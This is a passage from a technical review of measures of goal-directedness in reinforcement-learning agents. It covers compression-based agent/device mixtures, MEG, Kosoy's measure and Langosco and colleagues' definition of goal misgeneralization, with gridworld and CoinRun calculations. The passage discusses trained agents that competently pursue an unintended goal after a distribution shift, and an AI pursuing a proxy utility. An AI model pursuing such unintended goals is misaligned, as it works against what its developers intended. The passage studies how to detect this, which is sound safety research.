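The device mixture combines direct rules in the same way. In the paper's experiments, a device chooses its action according to its context, which consists of what is in front of it and the direction in which it last moved. The observer has to learn the rule from the record. The first time a context occurs, each of the four actions gets probability 1/4. If the device has been in the context n times and took a certain action on c of those occasions, that action gets probability (c + 1)/(n + 4). The action on a first visit takes as many bits to encode as a random action, and actions on later visits take fewer if the device always reacts in the same way.

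Orseau and colleagues start with equal odds on the two mixtures. The probability that the system is an agent is then

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent mixture and the device mixture give to the recorded actions. Langosco and colleagues later used the same two mixtures in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization.

The mouse from the previous section shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose it goes to the cheese in all of 20 trials, with the cheese ten times on each side, and the observer considers two goals, getting the cheese and being on the left. (This calculation is also not in the paper.) The agent mixture encodes the record in ln 21 + ln 2, or 3.7 nats. A device that reacts to the side of the cheese has two contexts, each requiring ln 11, for a total of 4.8 nats. The odds are about 3 to 1 in favour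 of an agent, compared with a million to one when the alternative was random movement. A mouse that always runs left also gets odds of 3 to 1. As with the thermostat, a two-line rule describes either mouse almost as briefly as a goal does.

Trials in new situations would help, because a device needs a new table entry for each new context, whereas a goal and a planner already predict what an agent will do there. This is a numerical version of Dennett's reply about the lectern. More trials of the same kind would hardly help, because the device mixture soon learns both reactions.

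### Which rules and goals count as short

In principle, the observer could consider every rule that a computer can follow. Orseau and colleagues describe a version with the Solomonoff prior, which gives each program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits on a chosen reference machine. If some program describes the system correctly, the mixture needs at most ℓ bits more than that program to encode the record, however long the record gets.

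But the programs include planners, so a device could be a planner with a goal written into it. Such a device would behave exactly like an agent. Describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, equal to the length of the planner. That number depends on the reference machine and would be close to zero on a machine with a planner built in. The comparison would then no longer separate agents from devices.

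Their remedy is the speed prior, which also penalises programs for running longer. Planning is slow, so a device that contains a planner gets a lower prior probability. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes. If every device can also be described as an agent, everything may then look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty for the goal's length, for example by giving a goal of ℓ bits the weight 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. They don't derive the factor of two, and in borderline cases the result would depend on it. They accept this sort of dependence in general, since they regard agency as relative to an observer with particular knowledge and computing power.

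### The gridworld experiments

None of the experiments uses these universal priors. Orseau and colleagues built a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves up, down, left or right in the grid. The experimenter chose the triangle's moves, so the experiments tested the method on behaviour of a known kind, not on trained agents. The agent mixture contained four goals, one for each balloon. The device mixture used 24 contexts, each combining one of six kinds of cell the triangle could face with one of four directions for its last move. Code lengths are in nats.

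| Behaviour | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Choosing at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The first four results match what most people would say. The direct route gives odds of about 940 to 1 for an agent. The detour to the blue balloon gives much higher odds, nearly 100,000 to 1, although the triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed. So the probability of being an agent does not measure skill. A clumsy agent whose route is hard to explain as a reflex can get higher odds than a perfect one whose route is easy to explain that way. (For the wall-follower, the published log-probability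 of being an agent is −17.2, which does not match the difference of 25.5 between the two code lengths. Either number rules out an agent.)

The result for the wall-follower also depends on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues remark that an observer may be tempted to say the system wants to avoid walls, but that this impression fades once someone states the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". However, the agent mixture did not include the goal of avoiding walls. Adding it could narrow the gap, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

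The calculation gives a probability of 0.92 that the random-walk system is a device. But giving each action a probability of 1/4 takes only 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is less than either mixture needs. So neither description explains the behaviour, and the device description is just the closer of the two. A result of "device" can therefore mean that an agent has fallen back on a simple reflex or that it is acting at random. Both could be capability failures, but a developer would want to know which one occurred. To tell them apart, the observer needs to include random action as a third hypothesis.

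### Agents that change their minds

In a sixth trajectory, the triangle sets out for one balloon, then turns round and goes to the green one. No single goal explains this path. Encoding it takes 92.1 nats with the agent mixture and 64.5 with the device mixture, so the system is classified as a device even though it heads purposefully for two balloons in turn.

Orseau and colleagues solve this with a prior that lets the agent switch goals. At step t, it has a probability of 1/(t + 1) of dropping its current goal for another. If the agent never switches, this prior lengthens the description of its behaviour by at most ln(t + 1) nats, or about 3 nats over 20 steps. Each switch adds about ln(t + 1) plus the logarithm of the number of goals, which is 4.4 nats at step 20 with four goals. The description length of the sixth trajectory falls from 92.1 to 30.3 nats under this prior, and the system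 is classified as an agent by a wide margin. The calculation also gives the most probable goal at each step. No goal is clearly favoured while several balloons lie in the same direction, and the green one is favoured only once the triangle has entered the middle corridor.

The penalty for switching goals is essential because, without it, an observer could explain any wandering path as the perfect pursuit of one goal after another, and no agent would ever count as having lost its competence.

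### Sampling policies for sparse rewards

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) also use a ratio of probabilities, but they obtain it by sampling. They describe three ways to generate a policy. The first picks a random action for each state. The second draws a random reward between −1 and 1 for every state or transition and finds a policy that is nearly optimal for those rewards. The third does the same, but keeps rewards close to zero for all but some of the states or transitions. Such a sparse reward function is short to describe, and collecting its rewards usually requires looking several steps ahead. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under one method to its probability under a less goal-directed one.

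Nobody can compute these probabilities directly for a large environment, because that would mean going through all possible reward functions. Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of policies with two of the methods and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of coming from the more goal-directed method, the ratio is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9.

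They first tried this on 10,000 small random environments with 10 states and 4 actions. The classifier could tell optimal policies from random ones, mostly by checking whether a policy stays in the same state forever. Optimal policies do this less often, and they pass through states from which more states can be reached. With the same features, the classifier could not adequately separate sparse rewards from dense ones. In environments with less structure, there was little difference between optimal and random policies for the method to detect. When they drew 10,000 reward functions for one such environment, even the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times, so optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones.

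The second experiment used Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place. The experimenters trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and the classifiers learned to distinguish them. To find out what the classifiers had learned, they took policies trained on the game's normal reward and changed 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers' ratings stayed about the same. The experimenters then swapped actions throughout these policies, but kept the taxi still in any state where it had stayed put before, and the ratings again did not change. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays where it is.

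The Taxi results are reported as inconclusive, but as a test of retained competence they are a clear failure. The score would have to detect breakdowns like a taxi that drives in loops and delivers nobody. The problem may be with the classifier rather than the ratio it estimates, but an observer only has the estimate.

In the third experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. For some copies, the training signal came from every token (a word or part of a word), and for others from only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each text. A classifier based on the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds apart, and it still ranked them in the right order when the models had been fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that sparse training leaves a recognizable trace, but not that the models pursue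 goals, since the classifier did not measure what they were trying to bring about. Xu and Rivera warn that it may be picking up peculiarities of the fine-tuning process.

### How short a program could do as well

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy proposes a measure that makes the connection with compression explicit. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, calls it the algorithmic descriptive agency measure. For a policy π it is

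g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. U is a utility function, and M is the agent's prior beliefs about its environment. The minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much average utility as π under those beliefs. The first term is therefore the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent, and the second is a penalty for the bits needed to describe the goal and the beliefs.

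Suppose a goal takes 100 bits to specify, and no program shorter than 1,000 bits does as well at it as some agent. The agent then scores at least 1,000 − 100 = 900. If a 20-bit program such as "always go right" does as well as the agent, the same goal contributes 20 − 100 = −80, which is no evidence of agency. A contrived utility function that rewards the agent for doing whatever it does also provides no evidence of agency, because it takes about as many bits to describe as the policy, so the difference is close to zero.

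Kosoy also considers variants that replace the single shortest program with a simplicity-weighted prior over policies. The first term then depends on how small a share of policies does as well as the agent, with shorter programs counting for more. The idea is still that success is a sign of agency when few simple policies could match it.

No policy can score much more than the length of its own description, so Kosoy reads the score as the number of bits in that description that contribute to the policy's agency. A long description does not guarantee a high score. A table of random actions takes many bits to write down, but short programs should do just as well at any simple goal. Kosoy conjectures that random policies nearly always score low, but has not proved it.

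Because of the upper limit, a program can perform perfectly and still get a low score. For example, a chess program that searches every possible continuation to the end of the game would never make a mistake, but its score would be low because it can be written in a few lines. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* made this objection in general form, using a short program that approximates a perfect planner and runs for an enormous time. Kosoy agreed, and said that she regards the measure as a toy model and that a realistic version would have to account for computation as well as length. Orseau and colleagues needed the speed prior for a similar reason, since a program's length doesn't show how much computation it does when it runs.

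An observer cannot apply the measure in its current form to a trained network, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general and the observer would have to search over all computable utility functions.

### Differences from maximum entropy goal-directedness

The four measures differ in how they treat mistakes, in what they compare a goal with, and in whether they charge for complex goals:

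| Measure | Mistakes | Baseline | Charge for a complex goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | Soft-optimal: costly mistakes are rarer | Random action | None |
| Orseau and colleagues | ε-greedy: all mistakes are equally likely | A mixture of direct rules | The goal's prior weight |
| Xu and Rivera | Nearly optimal policies, solved for or trained | Random policies, or policies for dense rewards | Favours sparse rewards |
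| Kosoy | No model: only average utility counts | The shortest program that does as well | Length of the goal and beliefs |

A wrong assumption about how an agent makes mistakes can distort its score. An ε-greedy agent is as likely to walk off a cliff as to take a slightly longer path, whereas a soft-optimal agent rarely walks off the cliff. Kosoy's measure and MEG are closer to each other in this respect than Kosoy's is to the other two, because for a given goal they depend on the policy only through its average utility.

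MEG doesn't penalise goals that take longer to describe, which matters most when the record is short, such as a few recordings of an agent after a shift. In CliffWorld, the search could give each of the 40 squares its own utility. If each value took just one bit to describe, the penalty would be 40 bits, or 27.7 nats, which is most of the 37.8 nats that an optimal policy scores in one run. The penalty would apply only once, while the evidence grows with every run, so after ten runs it would hardly matter.

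The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. It does much better than chance at reaching the right-hand end, so it would have a high MEG for that goal. Whether it is an agent in the sense of Orseau and colleagues depends on the rules the observer can use to describe its behaviour. If the rules can refer to obstacles, "move right, and jump when something is in the way" may describe its behaviour as briefly as a goal does. If they can refer only to pixels, a direct rule would have to be about as complicated as the network itself, and the goal would give a much shorter description.

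## Has a score been used to tell a wrong goal from a lost capability?

Researchers have used a score this way once, on a small scale. Langosco and colleagues included the comparison between agents and devices in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization and computed it for a few paths through a grid. Those paths came from hand-written rules, and no later work seems to have computed the two mixtures for a trained agent after a distribution shift.

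### Definition 2.1

Under their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, its reward is low and the agent mixture gives its behaviour a higher probability than the device mixture does, on average over its runs. Low reward shows only that something has gone wrong, so the definition relies on the comparison of mixtures to show that the policy is still acting towards a goal.

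The definition sets no threshold for "low" and doesn't mention training, so it would include a network that never learned its task but happens to head for one corner of every maze. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) restates the definition and adds that the policy must have earned a high reward in training, which excludes such a network.

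The formal version also drops the informal version's condition that the agent appears to optimize a different reward. The CoinRun agent that heads for the coin every time but dies on the way in 70 levels out of 100 therefore meets the formal definition even though it has the intended goal, because its reward is low and wanting the coin explains its route. Langosco and colleagues give a formula for the probability of each goal, which is that goal's share of the agent mixture. An observer could use it to exclude this case by requiring that the intended goal not be the most probable one.

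In their conference slides for the paper, Langosco and colleagues list "the policy is capable" and "the policy is goal-directed" as separate facts about a misgeneralizing agent. Definition 2.1 tests only whether the agent is goal-directed, so it shows retained competence only if being goal-directed implies being competent. It may not, since the triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away got very high odds of being an agent.

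The phrase "on average" can mean several things. If an observer averages the raw probabilities, a few easily described runs determine the result. In the experiment below, for example, the agent mixture assigns one purposeful path about 4,400 times the probability of another. Averaging the logarithms, which amounts to comparing code lengths, avoids this problem. The observer must still decide whether to score each run separately, choosing a goal afresh each time, or to look for one goal that explains all the runs together.

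Langosco and colleagues also don't specify how to predict behaviour from a goal. One option they mention is to make the probability of a run proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward. This is the formula without a rationality parameter, so the result depends on the units of reward, as it did for the mouse.

The other option is to train an agent on each candidate reward function and see what it does. These forecasts would include the mistakes that trained agents make, but Langosco and colleagues call the calculation intractable. Training one agent took them about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so training one for each of 400 candidate goals would take about 12,000 hours. They chose neither option for their experiment and instead used the ε-greedy agent of Orseau and colleagues, averaged over all error rates.

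### The gridworld test

Laurent Orseau, who had helped devise the method in 2018, ran the experiment, which two of his co-authors had specified. An agent moves up, down, left or right in a 20-by-20 grid with walls. The experimenters fixed a usual start square and a usual goal square, and generated four kinds of path by the following rules. The last three columns give the code lengths in nats and the resulting probability that the system is an agent.

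| Kind of path | How they generated it | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Shortest path from a random square to the usual goal square, where the goal is | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path from a random square to the usual goal square, although the goal is now at a random square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves from a random square for 50 steps, unless the path meets the usual route from start to goal, which it then follows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
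| Robust | Shortest path from a random square to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The third rule imitates a network that has memorised one route and doesn't know what to do anywhere else.

Langosco and colleagues built the agent mixture from one goal for every square that the agent could enter, all with equal weight. Each goal gives a reward of 1 on its own square and 0 elsewhere. The device had a much narrower input, consisting only of the type of square (empty, wall, start or goal) in front of it, in the direction of its last move. It had no information about its own position, or about where the goal was until the goal was in front of it.

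The definition gives the intended result in all four cases. Based on the code lengths, the odds in favor of an agent are several million to one or more for the three purposeful paths, while the odds against one are about 14 to 1 for the random path. Reward then distinguishes the misgeneralizing policy from the robust one, since only the robust policy reaches the goal after the goal moves.

However, this is about the easiest version of the task. The in-distribution, misgeneralizing and robust paths are all shortest paths to a single square, and the first two differ only in where the experimenters placed the goal. So the mixtures only had to distinguish shortest paths from a random walk, and the square at the end of each shortest path was always on the list of goals. Langosco and colleagues designed the misgeneralizing paths to resemble the behaviour of their trained maze agents, but because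 these paths are shortest by construction, they contain none of a trained agent's mistakes.

The capability failure is also less clearly a device than its label suggests. Encoding 50 random moves takes 50 × ln 4, or 69.3 nats, if the observer treats all four moves as equally likely. The device mixture takes 69 nats and the agent mixture 72, so neither explains the behaviour better than chance. The same was true of the longer random walk in the 2018 experiments. The mixtures were not tested on systematic but useless behaviour, such as running in a loop or pushing against a wall.

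Langosco and colleagues do not say how many paths they generated, and their table's caption refers to the four paths shown in a figure. The table therefore gives no error rate. An observer would want to know how often a random walk is classified as an agent, or a purposeful path as a device, before relying on the verdict for a single policy.

The list of goals is narrow too, since it contains only fixed squares, and Langosco and colleagues did not use the prior that lets an agent switch between goals. Without that prior, the triangle that headed for two balloons in turn had looked like a device. An agent that misgeneralizes by collecting one useless object after another could look like a device for the same reason. So could the agent that followed a bad partner through the coloured spheres, because its target keeps moving. Low reward and a "device" verdict would then suggest a capability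 failure, although both agents would be acting skilfully.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is of limited practical use, because a useful prior over goals is hard to write down and the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They add that the division into agents and devices is restrictive, and that systems made of several agents don't fit this division naturally.

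### Moving right and getting stuck

Langosco and colleagues summarise their CoinRun agent's goal as "move right", which could just as well describe a reflex. A simplified version of this policy is a good test of the definition. Suppose an agent starts at the left edge of an open row in the 20 by 20 grid and moves right 19 times to the last square. The calculations that follow use Orseau and colleagues' formulas but are not in either paper.

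The device always faces an empty square after a move to the right, so the whole run belongs to one context. (This ignores the first step, which has no previous move.) The device mixture gives the run a probability of

3! × 19! / 22! = 1/1,540

which is a code length of 7.3 nats. For the agent mixture, the only goal that fits well is the last square of the row. Given that goal, the run has a probability of 1/20, because the observer doesn't know the error rate in advance. The observer then divides by the number of goals on the list:

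| Goals on the list | Agent (nats) | Device (nats) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 7.3 | Agent, 19 to 1 |
| 77 | 7.3 | 7.3 | Tie |
| 400 | 9.0 | 7.3 | Device, 5 to 1 |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every row of the table. An observer who considers four possible goals would find goal misgeneralization, while one who considers every square would find a capability failure. The second observer would reach the same conclusion on a larger grid. On a grid of n by n squares, the agent mixture wins only if the observer's list has fewer than (n + 1)(n + 2)/6 goals, and a list of all n² squares is always longer.

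The verdict also depends on how the observer models a device. Langosco and colleagues, in their appendix, describe a device as a fixed table of reactions with a single unknown error rate, whereas the formula of Orseau and colleagues gives each context its own probabilities for all four actions. With a fixed table, describing the device takes ln 4 nats for the one relevant entry and ln 20 for the error rate, assuming, as in the agent formula, that an error is always a different action. The total of 4.4 nats ties with an agent description that picks one goal from a list of four and beats one that picks from any longer list.

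Suppose the agent is stuck and pushes against a wall on its right for 50 steps. The 2018 device formula gives 10.1 nats. The square where the agent is stuck is one of the 400 goals in the agent mixture. If each step there earns the reward, pushing against the wall is the best way to stay, and the agent mixture gives 9.9 nats, slightly less than the device mixture. After 200 steps, the odds are 17 to 1 in favour of an agent.

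With 400 goals, these formulas wrongly classify the runner as a capability failure and the stuck agent as a case of goal misgeneralization. Penalizing the goal's length does not prevent the second error, because naming one square out of 400 adds little length and the run of identical moves is long. The fixed-table device would classify the stuck agent correctly, at 5.3 nats, but it would still score better than the runner's goal.

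Joining the runs before choosing a goal corrects both errors. If the runner crosses the same row ten times, the observer has to name its goal only once, and even with 400 goals the odds are 15 to 1 that it is an agent. If the other policy gets stuck on a different square in each run, no single square explains the joined record, and the odds strongly favor the device mixture. Joining the runs helps identify the runner as an agent only if the list contains a goal that stays the same across runs. For a runner that starts in different rows, the list would have to include "reach the right-hand edge".

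### Later work on trained agents

Later papers have mostly kept the informal definition and replaced the mixtures with something easier to measure. Nait El Barj and Sautory trained a mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner, then tested it in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They measured capability by the reward in training and generalization by the reward in the test mazes. The mouse earned the maximum reward in training, so it had learned to get through mazes. But neither measure distinguishes a mouse that runs expertly to the wrong corner in the test mazes from one that wanders about.

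The paper *CoinRun* (2023) formally defines goal misgeneralization without using mixtures. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent's behaviour maximizes some other reward function both in training and after the shift, but maximizes the intended reward only in training. This definition takes training into account, but it puts no restriction on the other reward function, so it brings back the problem that any behaviour is optimal for some reward function.

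Someone who already knows the likely alternative goal can measure competence at it directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that their trained agents performed well on levels where the intended and alternative goals call for the same behaviour, then computed the agents' return on the alternative goal in levels where the goals conflict. Where return on the intended goal was low, return on the alternative goal tended to be high, and they conclude that the agents kept enough skill to pursue the alternative goal. When the goal is known, MEG would add little to this return except a common scale.

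Shah and colleagues also relied on counts, for an agent that collects apples and can pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. By step 25 the agent has often destroyed all the monsters, so shields are no longer useful. In the 200-step episodes, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on episodes of that length. The comparison shows how the shorter training changed the agent's behavior, but the experimenters had to know to count shields.

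Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing whether supposed goals predict behaviour. They trained 298 agents, in one or two stages, to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. They then ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

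To test whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores, which is the soft-optimal rule for two options. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The object with the higher score was the more popular one in about 90% of the test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

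So the agents had consistent preferences in situations that their training had not covered, and a few numbers were enough to predict them. This is evidence that the agents had goals, but it doesn't show that they were good at reaching them. Suppose an agent reaches a red cross in five runs out of 100, a blue ring in two, and neither in the other 93. The scores could predict its preference for the cross, even though it rarely reaches either object. Judging its competence requires the runs that time out, which the accuracy figure excludes.

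Theoretical work has moved towards a stricter condition. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines an agent as robustly capable only if its policy is optimal under every possible shift. In its example, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. When the wind gauge jams and always reads zero, a robustly capable system learns of the fault and infers the wind from the other instruments. This condition suits proofs, but a trained network fails it by making one avoidable mistake, so the condition cannot distinguish a slightly imperfect agent from one that has lost all its skills.

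Xu and Rivera noted that Orseau and colleagues had tested their method only in small gridworlds, and tried a ratio of probabilities on trained systems. They compared ways of generating policies, but did not examine whether an agent that fails after a shift has kept its competence.

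## How would the score have to be applied after a shift?

An observer who uses MEG to test whether an agent has stayed competent has to compute it again in the new environment, because the training score depends only on what the agent does in the situations it meets during training.

### Why a training score does not carry over

MEG averages over runs of the agent's own policy, so each situation counts in proportion to how often the agent gets into it, and situations it never meets don't count. If the coin is always on the right in training, what the agent would do with a coin on the left can't affect its training score.

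MacDermott and colleagues list as a limitation that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if their first actions lead them to different regions. In a made-up example, a maze has an east wing and a west wing, each with ten junctions in a row. Each junction has cheese on one side, worth +1 if the mouse gets it and −1 if it doesn't. One mouse would always find the cheese in the east wing but would move at random in the west wing. It enters the east wing, so its MEG for cheese is 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats. Another mouse would behave the same way at all 20 junctions, but it enters the west wing and scores 0. The two policies differ in only one of 21 situations, and lengthening the wings would increase the gap between their scores without limit.

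A shift can do the same to a single mouse. If someone closes the door to the east wing, the mouse that scored 6.9 will score 0 without any change in its policy.

More data from training would not solve the problem. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on what an observer can learn from such data, even about an agent that always takes the action it believes is best and knows exactly what its actions do in training. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The observer has complete statistics for both treatments and wants to predict which one the AI would choose when another drug fixes the patients' blood pressure. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the AI could believe that B is anything from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than A, so the observer cannot rule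 out either choice.

That calculation assumes the observer can see the utility the AI is pursuing. Suppose the AI instead pursues a proxy that agrees with the real measure of health in at least 90% of the cases where the real measure is good. The range then widens to between 0.64 worse and 0.82 better. If the AI learns that part of its environment has changed but not how, the training data does not narrow down its choice at all.

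So the observer has to watch the agent after the shift. In principle, the causal diagrams behind MEG make it straightforward to compute the score there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* represents a distribution shift as an intervention on such a diagram, which gives some variables new probabilities and leaves the rest as they were. For example, a system that learned from weather reports with a mean temperature of 10°C may have to deal with reports from a country where the mean is 20°C. The intervention produces another diagram of the same kind, so the observer can compute MEG in it. But moving the coin or weakening the jump changes which actions serve a goal, so the observer can't reuse the forecasts from training and has to recompute the soft-optimal policies, the agent's average utility and the best β.

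### A candidate criterion

Nobody seems to have published a criterion for goal misgeneralization based on MEG, but the definition suggests one. After the shift, the agent should have a low score for the intended goal and a high score for the alternative goal, about as high as it was before the shift. The observer should use the signed version of MEG throughout.

A one-step version of CoinRun shows how this would work. The calculation is not from the literature. The agent moves left or right once. The intended goal gives +1 for getting the coin and −1 for missing it, and the alternative goal gives +1 for ending on the right and −1 for ending on the left. In training, the coin is always on the right. After the shift, it is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent can see where it is. The table gives MEG in nats for four agents that all go right 90% of the time in training.

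| Behaviour after the shift | "Coin" before | "Right" before | "Coin" after | "Right" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Goes to the coin 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves at random only if the coin is on the left | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Before the shift, going right and getting the coin are the same thing, so the agent that goes right and the agent that follows the coin are indistinguishable. After the shift, the agent that goes right gets the coin half the time, as random play would, so its score for the coin is zero. Its score for going right is as high as it was in training, so this agent meets all three conditions. The coin-follower's scores are the reverse. The random agent scores zero for both goals, which is a capability failure.

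The fourth agent shows a more realistic capability failure. Because its weights are frozen, it still goes right 90% of the time in levels that look like its training levels, which make up half of the levels after this shift. It moves at random only when it sees a coin on the left. Overall, it gets the coin 70% of the time and ends up on the right 70% of the time, so it has the same small positive score for both goals, which an observer might mistake for weak pursuit of either one. Scoring the levels with the coin on the left separately removes the ambiguity, because the agent's score there is zero for both goals.

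### Low, high and unchanged

The criterion does not define a low score for the intended goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese, where searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. They use cases like this to argue that the measure depends on how someone chooses to model the goal and the environment. MEG is zero for every policy in this grid, as it was for the mouse that followed a lamp, and an observer could mistake the zero for a sign that the mouse has stopped wanting cheese. Before applying the criterion, the observer should check that a policy that does pursue the intended goal would score well in the new environment.

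In the full game, the runner's score for the coin would probably not fall to zero, because the runner would bump into more coins than an agent that presses buttons at random near the start. The observer could compare the runner's score with that of an agent that can't see the coin, much as Langosco and colleagues did with hit rates.

A fair comparison of the alternative goal's scores before and after the shift must also allow for differences between the environments. MEG adds up over decisions, so a longer level can raise the score. The score also depends on how difficult the goal is. In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues found that an optimal policy scored 37.8 nats when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 when it was three squares long. If a shift had widened the goal in this way, the score would have fallen by more than half even for an agent that still played perfectly. One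 solution is to divide each score by that of an optimal policy for the same goal in the same environment. The agent that goes right 90% of the time then gets 53% both before and after the shift.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different denominator, the performance an agent could achieve by making full use of its own capabilities. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1. This is useful for finding out whether a language model uses the capabilities it has, but it doesn't test retained competence, because an agent that has lost most of its skill would still score near 1 if it made full use of what remained.

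Comparing with the score before the shift also helps exclude goals that fit by accident. Suppose the shift leaves the coin on the right but reverses the controls, so that pressing "right" moves the agent left. An agent that still presses "right" 90% of the time now ends up on the left 90% of the time. Its score is −0.37 for the coin and 0.37 for being on the left. The agent has simply not adjusted to the reversed controls, but these two scores alone would suggest that it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In training, however, its score for being on the left was −0.37. The agent was avoiding the left then, so training is unlikely to have taught it to go there. This check works only with signed scores, because the unsigned score for being on the left is 0.37 both before and after the shift.

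### Agents as systems that would adapt

An agent that wanted to be on the right would start pressing "left" once it learned that the controls were reversed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent this way, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

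The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way from the one it chose. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% of the time if it chooses left. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to notice, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left. It will also switch if the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the wrong way.

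In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the slipperiness of the ice, the usual place of the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule are mechanism variables, which govern how the ordinary variables depend on each other. The mouse can learn about a change to a mechanism variable because the change lasts for many trials, but it can't adapt to a change to an ordinary variable, which affects only one trial after the mouse has finished learning. To find the agents in a system, an algorithm varies one variable at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which decision rules respond to which changes.

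It then cuts links to find out what the agent values for its own sake. If the experimenters make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. MEG can't always make this distinction.

Kenton and colleagues use the same idea to criticize the compression account of Orseau and colleagues. When a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is so short that naming a goal can't shorten it. The compression account is also based only on what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock as an agent. MEG has a similar weakness because it measures behaviour in one environment, not how that behaviour would change in another.

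### Comparison with MEG

The definition is hard to apply to goal misgeneralization because it depends on whether the process that created a system counts as part of that system. An ordinary thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. They consider the training process an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but say the finished policy generally isn't one because it is frozen.

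A frozen CoinRun network would therefore usually fail to count as an agent, whether it runs expertly to the wrong place or gets stuck in front of a crate. Including the training process in the system doesn't help. If the designers had put the coin on the left during training, the process would have produced a network that goes left, so the system adapts to where the coin is. The coin would then count as the goal under the test, even though the finished network ignores it.

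Even without this problem, the algorithm gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it can't show that an agent has lost half of its skill after a shift, which would lower the agent's MEG. The proof that the algorithm finds the right agents also assumes that each agent responds optimally to every change, which no trained network does.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that someone has to decide which variables are mechanisms, and that Kenton and colleagues don't define the term. The same mouse problem can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the drawings. The mouse's MEG is the same in both. MEG also doesn't require the utility to be a variable in the system, though the observer still has to choose the decisions and the target variables.

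MacDermott and colleagues describe the dependence on one distribution as the main drawback of MEG, and suggest that computing it on interventional distributions, those that result from changing the environment, may fix this. A true goal would keep predicting the agent's behaviour across shifts, while a spurious one would predict it only where the two coincide. They left this extension to future work, and none seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. For goal misgeneralization, the extension would have to keep the policy fixed while the environment changes, whereas Kenton and colleagues let the policy adapt.

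### Should one goal fit every environment?

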